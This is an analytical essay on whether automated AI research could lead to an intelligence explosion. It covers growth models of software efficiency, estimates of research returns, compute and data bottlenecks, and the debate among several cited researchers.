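Some researchers would presumably also keep looking for a way past the plateau. They would find it hard to tell a permanent limit from a temporary one, and a new approach to AI might be very valuable even if it was unlikely to succeed.

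A case at OpenAI suggests that researchers find other uses for compute when they can't continue with their main work. In August 2026, the company imposed security restrictions on its Astra model. Over the following week, the compute used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. Compute use on other models rose by 17 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. This is weak evidence about a plateau, since the researchers switched between models only briefly and the company still expected its models to improve.

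### How fast machine research could grow

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how much machine research would grow in the decade after it reaches parity with human research. They count research in all fields, including medicine, physics and mathematics. Their "AI research effort" is the amount of research-related thinking that all AI systems do, measured by the number of human researchers needed to contribute as much. It excludes money and experimental equipment. At parity, machines would contribute as much as all of the world's roughly ten million human researchers.

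Their conservative scenario makes three main assumptions. By the time of parity, a power shortage has already stopped training runs from growing. AI's contribution to AI research does not set off a feedback loop in which software improves faster and faster. Algorithmic efficiency and inference compute continue to grow, but about 30 percent more slowly than in 2025. The aggressive scenario assumes that parity comes soon, that developers can still scale up their training runs, and that the feedback loop occurs.

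| Growth per year after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | None | 2 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| Inference compute | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| AI research effort | 5 times | 25 times |
| AI research effort over ten years | About 10⁷ times | About 10¹⁴ times |

Even in the conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold a year, the product of gains in efficiency and inference compute (2.5 × 2). Over a decade, it grows ten-million-fold, while the number of human researchers, growing at 4 percent a year, would increase by about half. If individual models have stopped getting smarter, all the growth in research effort has to come from running more copies or running them for longer.

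The calculation assumes that a gain in training efficiency allows an equal gain in the number of copies. But according to a footnote in the paper, the training efficiency of language models has to improve fourfold to make running them twice as efficient. In that case, a gain of 2.5 times in training efficiency would make running them only about 1.6 times as efficient. Research effort would then grow about threefold a year and 100,000-fold over the decade, which is still enormous but a hundredth of the headline figure.

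Inference compute also might not be able to grow a thousandfold in ten years if power shortages had stopped training runs from growing. Developers can spread inference over many data centres more easily than a single training run, but all of those data centres need electricity. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows by about 35% a year, or 20-fold over a decade. For inference compute to grow a thousandfold, spending would also have to rise about 50-fold.

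At this scale, technology would improve by a smaller factor than research effort. Using an economic model in which ideas get harder to find, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that ten million times the effort would raise the overall level of technology about 50-fold, equal to more than 300 years of progress at the past century's rate.

The scenario also may not avoid superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect growth after parity to take the machines' collective ability far beyond that of all humanity, even if no single model surpasses the best people.

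The scenario covers every field, so it does not specify how much of the effort would go to AI research. The machines would work wherever the returns were highest, which might be medicine or energy if AI had stopped improving. Even if AI research's share of the effort fell from 50 percent to 1 percent over the decade, the amount of AI research would still grow 200,000-fold in the conservative scenario.

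That growth also depends on how the owners of the chips use them. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the share of inference compute that goes to research stays roughly constant. If the owners moved their chips to more profitable work, research could shrink even as the number of machines at work kept growing.

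## Would diminishing returns end the research or only slow its results?

Diminishing returns would slow the results, but they would not by themselves end the research. In the standard economic model, an automated lab with a fixed number of chips never stops improving its software, although each doubling of efficiency may take longer than the last. If the lab keeps adding chips, progress settles at a steady rate. The research would end only if its funders lost interest in slower gains, somebody forbade it, or AI reached a hard limit.

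### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995 to describe technological progress in whole economies. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI in this form:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

*A* is the quality of AI software, which researchers usually measure as algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. *E* is the amount of research labour, human or machine. The two exponents describe how research works:

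- λ (lambda) is the benefit of extra labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.7, they make progress only about 1.6 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a staff of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If it is 1, the same staff adds the same absolute amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

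As long as people do the research, *E* depends on hiring. Under full automation the researchers are themselves software, and when the lab doubles the efficiency of its model, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Labour is then proportional to efficiency, or E = kA, where *k* depends on how many chips the lab gives to research. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = k^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

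and dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, k^λ · A^(λ−β).

Better software therefore affects growth in two opposite ways. It supplies more researchers, which matters more if λ is large, and it uses up the easier ideas, which matters more if β is large. The returns to research effort are the ratio of the two, r = λ/β:

- If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and progress accelerates.
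- If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays the same, and efficiency doubles at regular intervals.
- If r is below 1, the growth rate falls, and progress fades.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses r for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β rather than for λ/β. Both quantities equal 1 at the boundary between fading and acceleration, and they are also equal whenever β is 1, but otherwise they differ. If λ is 1 and β is 2, for example, λ/β is 0.5 and Ord's r is 0.

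The equation includes the number of researchers but not their intelligence. Ord describes such models as showing a "labour explosion" and treats them as a lower bound, because machines could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Chan and colleagues account for this by treating a gain in capability as equivalent to a proportional increase in the number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

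### One case of acceleration and one of fading

Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that software improvements now double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. They average estimates of the exponents from three fields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4.

The growth rate depends on A^(λ−β), which here is A^0.39. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. Growth becomes ten times as fast after 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine, Chan and colleagues add up the shrinking intervals:

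4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Efficiency would be about 500 times higher than at the start, compared with about 14 times if it had kept doubling every 4.5 months.

Progress fades, for example, if λ = 0.7 and β = 1, which makes r equal to 0.7. Each doubling then takes 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as long as the one before. Ten doublings take about 11 years, compared with under four at a constant pace.

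| | r ≈ 1.4 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 10 months |
| Tenth doubling | 12 days | 4.5 months | 29 months |
| All ten doublings | 18 months | 45 months | 136 months |

In the fading case, the growth rate never reaches zero. After ten doublings of efficiency it is an eighth of its starting value, and after a century efficiency still grows by about 3 percent a year. Research effort keeps rising, because ten doublings let the same chips run about a thousand times as many machine researchers, but together they improve efficiency at a slower rate than the original staff did.

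Fading progress also does not rule out superintelligence. A thousandfold gain in efficiency over 11 years might be enough to produce it, in which case a low r would only have delayed it. Superintelligence would never arrive only if progress hit a ceiling below it or slowed so much that people gave up before reaching it.

In the accelerating case, if the intervals keep shrinking at the same rate, they never total more than about 19 months, so the equation gives infinite efficiency by then. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the model breaks down here, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and chip speed is limited. Ord adds that a true mathematical explosion would require the time to build each new generation of AI to shrink towards zero.

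The λ value of 1.40 is also suspicious, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress more than twice as fast. Duplicated work should pull λ below 1, and in Jones's model, as Ord presents it, λ cannot exceed 1. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be just under 1 and progress would hold almost steady. If λ were 1 but r stayed at 1.4, progress would still accelerate, and growth would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast.

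### What growing compute would change

Both cases assume that the lab never gets any more chips. Ord writes machine labour as compute multiplied by efficiency, E = CA, so a lab can employ more machine researchers either by improving its software or by buying chips. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to

C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Suppose that compute grows at a steady rate *g* and that r is below 1. Growth in compute pushes the expression up at the rate λg. Growth in efficiency pulls it down at (β − λ) times the growth rate of efficiency. If efficiency grows quickly, the downward pull wins and progress slows. If it grows slowly, the upward push wins and progress speeds up. The two balance when efficiency grows at the rate

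λg / (β − λ)

With λ = 0.7 and β = 1, algorithmic efficiency grows about 2.3 times as fast as compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips doubles every seven months. If a lab's research compute kept growing that fast, its algorithmic efficiency would continue to double about every three months, even as ideas got harder to find.

Progress would also continue with much slower growth in compute. If continued research improved chips at the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, a lab with a flat budget could expand its compute by about 35 percent a year, and its software would double in efficiency roughly once a year.

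The long-run rate of progress depends on how fast research compute grows, not on how much there is. If a company permanently moved half its research compute to other work, its software would eventually be about a fifth as efficient as it would otherwise be, but the software would return to the same growth rate. If the company stopped adding research compute, *g* would be zero and progress would fade as in the 11-year example. So when r is below 1, steady progress lasts as long as someone keeps adding compute.

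### Estimates of the returns

The main estimates of r come from a 2025 study of three fields of AI by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of people publishing papers. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration in all three fields.

These estimates of r are very uncertain, however. The 90 percent interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and from 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning. The last two intervals include both acceleration and pronounced fading, and the one for reinforcement learning includes the fading case worked out above, where r is 0.7.

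The number of paper authors is also a rough measure of research labour. A narrow count leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas proved useful, and a broad one includes people who contributed nothing. Either error distorts the estimate of r if the number of people wrongly left out or included grew at a different rate from the number who contributed.

Ho and Whitfill therefore made another estimate of r from OpenAI's own inputs between 2022 and 2025. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while they estimated that efficiency grew about threefold. They gave compute a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending, so the combined inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year. That is slightly faster than efficiency grew, which puts their estimate of r just below 1.

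They then corrected the estimates for compute. Labour and compute grew together in the past, but in an explosion driven by software alone, only labour would grow. If labour has a weight of one-third, doubling it while compute stays fixed raises total research effort by only 26 percent. The effective value of r is then a third of the original estimate, so central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, and progress fades in every field. How far extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute is disputed.

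The correction matters a lot if the stock of chips is fixed. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of efficiency would take about 1.46 times as long as the last, and ten doublings would take about 35 years. But if the lab's compute grew both for experiments and for running machine researchers, efficiency would still grow about 2.6 times as fast as compute in the long run. Ho and Whitfill's correction is a strong argument against an explosion on existing chips but a weak one against continued progress.

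Other errors could make estimates of r too high or too low. Historical estimates may credit algorithms with gains that were possible only because training compute was growing too. The transformer, for example, helps large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme illustration in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and training compute. If compute is 100 and efficiency is 50, capability is 5,000. Doubling efficiency to 100 doubles capability to 10,000, but further algorithmic improvements have no effect until the lab gets more compute.

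On the other side, most estimates leave out improvements to the software tools around a model and improvements made after its initial training. A brilliant researcher may also achieve things that no number of mediocre ones could, so smarter models might contribute more than the equation accounts for. Existing estimates also use training efficiency, while the number of copies a lab can run depends on inference efficiency, and nobody knows whether r is similar for the two.

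### How close is AI research to sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues try to answer this with data on current models. They ask whether AI progress could accelerate without any growth in human labour or compute from outside, and calculate the strength of the feedback loop by multiplying three numbers:

- The return to research is the percentage gain in efficiency from one percent more research effort. They set it at 1, because both efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year.
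- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5 on the scale they use, where one point of the Epoch Capabilities Index is one unit. An efficiency gain of 1 percent therefore adds about 0.065 points.
- The response of research effort to capability is the percentage by which a model one point better raises research effort. This is the number nobody has measured well.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. Suppose a new model scores one point higher on the index than the last and raises research effort by 15 percent. The extra effort eventually yields about 15 percent more efficiency, which adds another point, and the cycle can repeat at full strength. If the model raises effort by less than 15 percent, each round is weaker than the one before.

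Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain from a longer period, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's coding agent, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet. If AI made research four times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain was about 9 percent per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4.

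The result depends heavily on each input. The fourfold gain is probably too high, and a twofold gain over the same 16 points would mean only about 4 percent per point. A twelvefold gain would have met the threshold, but staff have informally reported gains that large only with better models, which means the gains are spread over more than 16 points. Labour is also only one part of research effort.

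The threshold could also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate that it grows tenfold when all software improvements are included. If that estimate is right and inputs still triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 percent, so the observed 9 percent would be enough for acceleration to sustain itself. They also expect the gain per point to rise, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that acceleration is probably not self-sustaining yet but could become so in the near future.

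A loop below the threshold still makes research faster. At 9 percent per point, the loop has about 56 percent of the strength needed for an explosion. If more staff or chips raise efficiency growth by one percentage point, the resulting better models add another 0.56 points, those add 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. Progress could therefore run at around twice its old speed without an explosion, so the doubling that METR measured at Anthropic does not show that one has begun.

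### Naam's case against an explosion

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, draws on the same model and estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The numbers Cunningham and colleagues use imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. Under Cunningham and colleagues' other assumptions, a gap as wide as Naam's would mean AI had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the same 16 points. That is much less than Anthropic's staff reported, but it overlaps with the 1.4- to 2-fold gain in METR's survey.

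Naam expects AI to keep improving very fast by the standards of almost any other technology, but denies that a sudden explosion is coming soon. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's reasons: OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, successive gains in capability yield smaller speed-ups, and faster progress takes exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign in September that progress was accelerating. In a later essay, Naam argued that large groups of agents are less effective than many people think. In the growth equation this would mean a low λ, so the huge machine workforce of an automated lab would achieve less than its size suggests.

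The part of Naam's essay about acceleration has held up worst. Five weeks after the essay, METR published its estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled. Lorica notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz reads the assessment as evidence that strong diminishing returns have not yet appeared. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

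METR's finding is uncertain, but it is good evidence that there has been some speedup. It is weaker evidence about r. A search for bottlenecks over the coming year provides little evidence about returns after ten more doublings, and those later returns would determine how long research kept producing results after human-level AI.

Progress can also speed up while each unit of it costs more than the last. Smith describes an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that found this pattern in AI. They concluded from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Developers are spending much more on AI labour. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If inputs like this are growing much faster than before, the return to research may be lower than the 1 that Cunningham and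 colleagues assume.

### Can narrow research improve general ability?

Lambert (2026) argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that an intelligence explosion requires models that can keep improving themselves, improvements that get bigger each time, and no loss of efficiency along the way. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three. Adding agents and compute brings more repetition, and the growing complexity of AI systems makes each further improvement harder. Lambert therefore expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

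How pessimistic linear growth is depends on what is being measured. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so exponential growth in efficiency appears as a straight line. Linear growth in benchmark scores is therefore consistent with an r of 1. Linear growth in efficiency would be much worse, because each doubling would take twice as long as the last.

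Lambert's most specific objection is that the research that agents can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text it has not seen, but improving that number does not always make the model more useful to people. Lambert says that in the later stages of training, over 90 percent of the difficulty is in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, which researchers have to gain without making the model worse at something else. The best researchers make many ideas work together, and an agent that works on one metric at a time gets little practice at this.

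Patel (2026) answers similar criticisms in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, arguing that AI research has many checkable measures of general progress, including prediction error, the speed at which a model masters an unfamiliar video game and the number of open mathematical problems it can solve. Improvements found on one measure also tend to carry over to other tasks. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, but it also works for predicting text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and those models are now useful in many other fields.

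Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel quotes, objects that defining a good measure is most of the work, because researchers have to turn a vague goal into one a model can pursue without gaming it. Patel replies that researchers already have such measures. Prediction error is easy to check and has always guided the early stage of training.

Lambert and Patel draw opposite conclusions from prediction error partly because they are considering reductions of different sizes. Large enough reductions have come with better models. Patel points out that GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3 at almost everything, even though it still cannot do a video editor's job. But the small reductions a research team works on day to day may bring no benefit that users notice. Agents that work to lower prediction error could therefore drive large advances and still leave much of the finishing work to people.

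Patel expects AI that is good at AI research to make as much progress in one year as the whole step from GPT-3 to GPT-6. The precedent is mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition to solving a famous open problem in about three years. This supports the view that machines will become excellent researchers, but it does not show how quickly ideas will run out afterwards. Even excellent researchers would face diminishing returns if β were larger than λ.

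### Growth spurts and ceilings

r can change over time. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will very likely be better at some parts of AI research than at others, and that progress will therefore come in growth spurts. The loop can sustain itself during a spurt, but it weakens once further improvement in the parts AI is good at adds little to progress.

Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts its compute use to 5 units and the total from 100 to 55, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Another tenfold improvement cuts the total to 50.5, a further gain of only 9 percent. By Amdahl's law, overall efficiency can never more than double, so the rapid gains end unless AI starts to improve the other process too.

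A spurt can also end because the component has little room for improvement. If the programs that carry out a model's calculations already use half of a chip's capacity, perfect programs could only double the speed. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still have a long way to go. AI is likely to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a model run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing a new kind of model. The quick gains may therefore come from the components with the least room for improvement.

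An outside observer would struggle to tell the early part of a spurt from the start of an explosion, since progress accelerates in both. Anthropic's doubling could be either. Data on which components were improving, and how close each was to its limit, would help distinguish them.

Algorithmic progress could also accelerate without making AI much better in general. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that AI research needs, such as optimising programs, from the broad abilities that matter in the rest of the economy. The narrow abilities may be enough to sustain the feedback loop. If broad abilities depend on other things, such as data about messy real-world work, each gain in efficiency may improve them less than the last. An automated lab could then have an r above 1 and produce exceptional results in programming and mathematics, while the model it was improving stayed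 at about human level in most other fields.

Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually drop below 1 because AI progress will run into computational and physical limits, although nobody knows how far away they are. Ord expects even explosive growth to flatten eventually into an S-shaped curve. In a simple version of this curve, the growth rate falls to half its original value when efficiency is halfway to the limit, and to a tenth when it is 90 percent of the way there. Near the limit, more chips could no longer keep progress steady, because a larger workforce would only reach the same limit sooner.

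## Could compute, data or time hold the research back?

If a lab ran short of chips for experiments, its progress would gradually slow, and it would have to move many of its automated researchers to other work. A shortage of data would push research towards problems where software can check the answers. The time needed for experiments and training runs would limit how fast progress could get, but wouldn't slow it down. Research effort itself would stop growing only if the supply of chips stopped growing, and even then the existing chips could still run automated researchers.

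### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and 1,000 chips for experiments. If it hires 900 more researchers but adds no chips, each researcher's share falls from ten chips to one. The researchers might make up for this by designing better experiments, dropping weak ideas early and testing the rest on smaller models. Or they might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Economists call labour and compute substitutes in the first case and complements in the second.

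The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one can replace the other. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If labour *L* and compute *K* have equal weight, the usual formula for their combined effect is

F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

With a fixed number of chips, it gives these increases in effective research effort:

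| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No increase | No increase |

When σ is 0.5, adding researchers can at most double the research effort, so an automated lab could do little to speed itself up with the chips it already had.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. For 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024, they collected the number of staff, the average wage, the rental price of chips and the compute used in training. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. Compute and labour are substitutes if the companies responded by buying far more compute per employee,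 and complements if they kept the ratio nearly fixed.

The first version of the calculation gave a σ of 2.58, meaning that compute per employee rose by about 2.6 percent for each 1 percent fall in the price of compute relative to wages. The companies therefore seemed to replace labour with compute quite easily.

The second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. To be sure that an idea works, a lab may have to test it at nearly the size of its latest model, and models were growing quickly. If the price of a calculation halves while the largest training run grows tenfold, a full-scale experiment costs five times as much. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, yet the companies did not replace experiments with people. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable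 from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Both versions use the same data, so their opposite answers come from different assumptions about how large a useful experiment has to be. Whitfill and Wu do not choose between them. The first has better data behind it, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result. The second could be badly wrong because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute and assumed that it always equalled a third of training compute. That assumption also fixes the number of full-scale experiments a company can run.

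The data also come from years when compute per researcher was rising. In the automated lab described earlier, it would fall from about 200 chips to less than a third of a chip, and no company has worked under such conditions. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that a developer could give its teams random amounts of labour and compute and see which teams got more done, though this would be expensive.

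If the second version is right, an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips is very unlikely. Whitfill and Wu show that one could happen only if software improvements became easier to find as software got better, and in that case human researchers alone could have started one. Better algorithms would not relieve the compute shortage either, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the next full-sized model by the same proportion.

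Machine researchers might also ease this bottleneck by learning to predict full-scale results from smaller tests. If tests at a thousandth of full size were reliable, a lab could run a thousand times as many with the same compute. Keeping models the same size would help too, because every new chip given to research would then increase the number of full-scale experiments a lab could run.

### Where research compute goes

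Experiments already use most of the compute that developers spend on research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. About 10 percent went to the final training runs of released models, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The total comes from documents OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread part of the cost over.

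Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the companies' IPO documents and found that final runs took 22.6 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments' share of the calculations performed is probably smaller than their share of spending.

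The spending shows how much developers value experiments, but not whether better thinking could replace some of them. It also casts doubt on one of Whitfill and Wu's inputs. They assume that other research uses a third as much compute as final training runs, but by Epoch AI's figures, it used nine times as much at OpenAI. A constant error in this ratio would not change their estimates of σ, but a shift in the ratio over the years would.

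A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Ten times the labour with the same compute makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, and ten times as much of both makes it ten times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share falls below half if Anthropic expanded its research compute in step with its staff's productivity.

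An automated lab could also shift chips between machine researchers and experiments, since both run on the same hardware. Under Tadepalli's formula, it would do best to use 55 percent of its research chips to run researchers and 45 percent for experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario in which AI research accelerates dramatically, puts much more weight on experiments. Its leading company uses only 5 to 10 percent of its compute to run AI researchers, 35 percent for their experiments and 20 percent to generate training data. A lab that followed this plan would run far fewer machine researchers than it could, but each would have more compute for experiments.

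If the stock of chips stayed fixed, a shortage of experiments would therefore gradually slow progress, but research would continue. AI systems that could not run enough experiments would move to work that needs few of them, such as proving theorems or making existing programs run faster.

### How long can compute keep growing?

The world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, which is the seven-month doubling mentioned earlier. This growth will probably slow a little even if nothing goes wrong. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The stock cannot grow faster than sales for long, so if sales keep growing at this rate, the doubling time will lengthen to about nine months.

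Frontier developers can expand their compute faster than the world's total grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, which Epoch AI puts at roughly three times its 2025 budget. But if the three companies' compute grew fourfold a year while the world's stock grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it within about three years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the industry built chips. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that building much faster would require "dramatic economic changes".

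Compute can probably keep growing at today's rate for a few more years, but not much longer unless AI makes the economy itself grow much faster. If a dollar buys about 35 percent more computing power each year, spending must grow about 1.85-fold a year for compute to grow 2.5-fold. Starting from $1 trillion, annual spending would reach about $12 trillion in four years, around a tenth of world GDP. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as the risk that AI research will "run out of GDP". Growth could also slow sooner if investors stop funding it at this pace.

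Limits on power and construction have not yet broken the trend. A power shortage would probably show up at the largest sites, because each needs its own electricity supply, but the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Local opposition has stopped some projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth in three years. The $85 billion is small next to yearly spending of nearly $1 trillion, but opposition could grow as sites get larger.

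A slowdown would affect progress in two ways. Training runs would grow more slowly, and so would the compute that researchers use to find better algorithms. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, each doubling of training compute or algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points:

- If training compute quadruples in a year and efficiency triples, models gain about 9 + 7 = 16 points.
- If spending is flat and compute grows by 35 percent, training compute adds about 2 points. Efficiency still adds 7 at first, for a total of 9.
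- Efficiency gains later slow as well. At one doubling a year, the long-run rate in the fading case worked out earlier, the total is about 6.5 points.

Progress would settle at about 40 percent of its former pace. If the stock of chips stopped growing, research effort and compute would level off at a high level, and progress would fade if returns to research were below 1.

### Better algorithms and bigger runs

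This arithmetic may exaggerate the importance of large training runs. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. On H100 chips running at 35 percent of their top speed and rented for $2 an hour each, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $160 million, less than half a percent of OpenAI's compute commitment for the year.

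Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent if most compute goes into finding better algorithms, as it did at OpenAI in 2024. A developer could then make rapid progress without larger final training runs, but a shortage of chips for experiments would still hold it back. This evidence comes from a company that has access to its own figures but also has an interest in how others measure its progress. Still, it suggests that a limit on the size of training runs would slow research less than a limit on total compute.

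Some algorithms help large models much more than small ones, so researchers would lose part of that benefit if training runs stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects the loss to be small, because developers measure their algorithms every few months or once a year, and training compute does not grow enormously in that time. In an invented example, a company trains this year's model with three times as much compute as last year's and calculates that the new algorithms are 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones. With last year's compute, they would have been 2.5 times as efficient.

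Measured differences can be larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for the first stage of training improve 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold at small scale. This suggests that progress would fade somewhat sooner in a lab whose training runs had stopped growing. It does not refute Davidson, because the runs compared differ in size far more than one year's model differs from the next.

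### Data from practice and data from the world

Lee's explanation of jaggedness, that models improve fastest where software can check their practice, also applies to older systems. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game go, surpassed every human player this way. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 essay, observes that the systems furthest ahead of people learned in environments where the game was "the entire world". The essay reported no sign that language models would follow the same path. They have since done so in mathematics, where answers are also easy to check, which supports Lee's explanation more than the essay's forecast.

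Slow feedback can make training take far longer. Suppose a model needs a million practice attempts and can make a thousand at once. If each attempt is a program that takes a minute to test, practice takes about 17 hours. If each is a business decision whose outcome takes six months to learn, it takes 500 years. A developer could shorten this by using past decisions or building a simulation, but a simulation reflects only what its builders understood about the business.

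Ord points out that even with unlimited compute, current methods might not succeed in fields that lack a clean way to score results. Existing data also leave out much of what people know from context or cannot put into words.

Researchers disagree about how far data already limits AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most apparent progress in algorithms is progress in data. They also cite a study by Anson Ho and others, which found that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the data they have, so data need not become a bottleneck. On Millidge's view, some gains cannot be repeated, since a developer that has already filtered the poor text out of its training data cannot gain much by filtering again. Practice environments for the later stages of training are easier to expand, and AI systems could help design them.

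Finding good data can also depend on luck. Interconnects describes a project in which a small set of synthetic exercises in following instructions also improved a model's mathematics, though nobody had intended it to. Automated researchers could try thousands of such data sets, but they would have to train a model on each one, so the shortage of chips would still limit them.

Deployed AI systems would supply some of the missing data. A model that handled a company's orders would record which ones arrived late, and wider use in the economy would produce more such records. But the world keeps changing, and Interconnects warns that a deployed model would need constant retraining just to stay as good as it was. Progress in robotics has been slow partly for this reason.

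Scarce data would mostly shift research effort between fields, not stop it. Labs would put more work into fields where results can be checked quickly, and into simulations, robots and records for the other fields. Progress would continue in mathematics and programming but fade elsewhere.

### How short can a round of research get?

Ord uses the term "generation time" for the time that one round of self-improvement takes, from when an AI system begins work on an improvement to when the improved system can begin the next. It differs from the doubling time, which also depends on how much each round achieves. If each round takes two years and improves the system fourfold, the doubling time is one year, but nobody can use the improvement until the two years are over.

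Ord illustrates the role of generation time with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If machines design chips, and each new chip doubles the machines' speed, the first generation might take two years, the second one year and the third six months. An infinite number of generations would fit into four years. If no generation can take less than three months, the first four still take three years and nine months, but after that there are only four a year. Speed would still grow 16-fold annually, but the growth rate would stop rising.

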